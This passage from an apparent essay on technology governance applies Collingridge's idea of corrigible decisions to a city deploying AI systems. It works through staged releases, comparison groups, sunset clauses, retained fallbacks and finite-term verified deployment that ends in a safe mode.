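Collingridge did not expect better predictions to solve this. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. If such a decision is mistaken, it does little harm, and people can discover the mistake and remove the harm quickly and cheaply. A monitor can only help people discover the mistake. Keeping the harm small and removable requires a suitable policy and a working fallback. The one-month toll trial on a single road meets all these criteria, but the citywide school assignment would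 probably fail most of them even with an excellent monitor.

According to Genus and Stirling, people often reduce Collingridge's advice to monitoring for errors. He also recommended keeping several options open, choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and preventing a technology from becoming too entrenched. A system made of many small units leaves more options than one made of a few very large ones. A city following this advice might use different assignment systems in different districts, so it could replace one without disrupting every school.

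Collingridge accepted that flexibility has a cost, but Croy objects that nobody can estimate it when a technology is new. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have known what monitoring it would cost. He adds that some mistakes are rare or trivial, and that urgent problems may justify a less flexible solution. He argues that without some ability to predict harm, there is no reason to prefer the correctable option.

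The pilot example is a partial answer to Croy. With perfect detection, the pilot has an expected result of 11p − 3, compared with 40p − 30 for immediate deployment. The pilot is better whenever p is below about 93 per cent, so the city can choose it without knowing whether p is 60 or 90 per cent. But the city does need a rough idea of how bad a mistake could be. If the worst loss from full deployment were 5 instead of 30, and p were 70 per cent, immediate deployment would have an expected result of 5.5, compared with 4.7 for the pilot.

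Such estimates are likely to be especially poor for social policy. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that risks have tended to be harder to manage when they depend strongly on behavioural, social or political responses. Croy recommends that the options under development always include some that are easy to correct. This is more modest than Collingridge's recommendation and suits the uncertainty.

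### Creating a way back

Several measures can put this advice into practice, provided that the city adopts them before people come to depend on the AI system.

| Measure | Main cost | Simplex condition it helps to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Most people wait longer for the benefits | A fallback that works, because few people depend on the system at first |
| Unexposed comparison group | Some people go without the benefits | Observation in time |
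| Expiry date | Repeated reviews, and uncertainty for people who need to plan | A valid model, if the review tests it and the city can end the policy safely |
| Retained alternative | Staff and equipment that the city seldom needs | A fallback that works |
| Finite-horizon deployment | Repeated verification and a safe mode that is always ready | A model that is valid within known bounds |

None of these measures supplies an agreed admissible set or ensures that people will ignore the switching rule, and an expiry date gives people something new to anticipate. If a road toll is due to end in June, drivers may put off buying a bicycle, and a review in May will underestimate how much they would have changed their travel if the toll were permanent.

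### Staged releases and comparison groups

A staged release protects people only if each stage lasts long enough for problems to appear. Suppose a city of a million people gives an AI system responsibility first for 10,000 residents, then for 100,000 and finally for everybody, and a fault takes 12 months to detect. With six-month stages, the system reaches everybody just as the city detects the fault. If the stages last 15 months, the city detects it when only 10,000 people have been exposed. But if the system works, full release comes after 30 months instead of 12. If full use is worth $1 million a month, the extra delay costs up to $18 million.

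A small stage, like the toll trial on one road, may also miss problems that appear only on a large scale. If 10,000 people scattered across the city receive new school places, their moves will hardly affect rents. The city could instead include everyone in one district, where neighbours influence one another and many families might want to move to the same streets. This trial would be more realistic, though one district may not represent the others.

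The comparison group shows what would have happened without the AI system. In Haifa, lateness rose at the centres with a fine but fell slightly at those without one, which made the time of year a much less likely explanation. But the group has to be large enough. Suppose 6 per cent of families normally move house each year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 9 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the city needs about 1,200 families in each group. It needs about 9,500 to detect a rise to 7 per cent, and more in either case if neighbours influence one another's decisions.

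Keeping the comparison group unaffected can be hard. Drivers who don't pay a toll still share the road with those who do, and families outside a school trial may face higher rents because of families in it. A similar city may then be a better comparison. The comparison may also be unfair to people who have to go without a system that might help them. Choosing them by lottery would at least avoid placing that burden on the groups with the least political influence.

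### Expiry dates and retained alternatives

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a policy unless somebody renews it, so it can limit harm even without an alarm. If approval for the faulty school assignments expired after ten months and the city then introduced the extra buses and tutors, it would gain the same $15 million as if it had detected the fault in month 10.

But the expiry date applies to sound policies too. With a 20 per cent chance of a fault, the expected gain is $3 million. If the city automatically ended every assignment system after ten months, and ending a sound one cost more than $3.75 million, the expiry date would do more harm than good. The review before renewal therefore has to distinguish sound systems from faulty ones, and the expiry date sets a deadline for that without providing any new evidence.

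Legislators can let a law with a sunset clause expire or make it permanent. The United States Congress let its ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" expire in 2004, ten years after passing it. Congress also gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. These outcomes don't show how often sunset clauses improve policy, because renewing a good law and ending a bad one would both count as success.

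An expiry date is also believable only if people could live with the policy ending. Keeping the old school buses and admissions staff makes it realistic for the city to refuse to renew the AI system. Without them, the city will be under great pressure to renew it whatever the review finds.

If the system has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, and the old arrangements would prevent $100 million of harm when it does, the city should be willing to pay up to $5 million a year to keep them. That limit depends heavily on the chance of failure, which will be hard to establish for a new system. The payment will also look like waste after several years without a failure.

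The city could reduce the waste by leaving a tenth of the schools under the old procedure. Their families would serve as a comparison group, and their staff would stay in practice. However, if the AI system failed everywhere, these staff would have to handle ten times as many children. They could help train new staff, but the city would need enough time to recruit them.

### Deployment for a limited term

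Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stricter form of expiry for guaranteed safe AI. Developers would verify and deploy the AI system for a finite period. If they could not verify it for another period, it would shut down or move to a safe mode. The time limit also makes verification easier because the proof does not have to cover events far in the future.

A shorter term has a stronger safety guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.001 chance of being wrong at each step, the lower bound on safety is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and about 37 per cent over 1,000. But if the developers repeat the same proof each term, the combined bound over ten successive 100-step terms is still about 37 per cent. To raise it, they have to use what they learn during each term to improve the model. If every review halved the chance of error, the combined bound for the ten terms would be about 82 per cent.

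For a social system, this improvement is uncertain because people can change their behaviour between reviews, so updating the model to match last term may not reduce its error next term. Short terms still help if behaviour changes slowly relative to their length. If people can react within days, as investors and depositors do, a monthly review will come too late.

The specification for each term should also require the system to finish in a state from which the safe mode works. A proof that the system will stay within its limits for ten weeks does not show that it can stop safely in week ten. The claims agency would have met all its limits for that long while cutting so many staff that it could no longer return to the old procedure.

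This would make the retained staff, food stocks or spare school places part of the safety proof. It could also make deployment less profitable, since an operator could not count on saving the full cost of the old service. Without such a requirement, an operator might reach the end of a term with no new proof and no working safe mode. It would then have to either stop a service people need or keep running an AI system it can no longer show to be safe.
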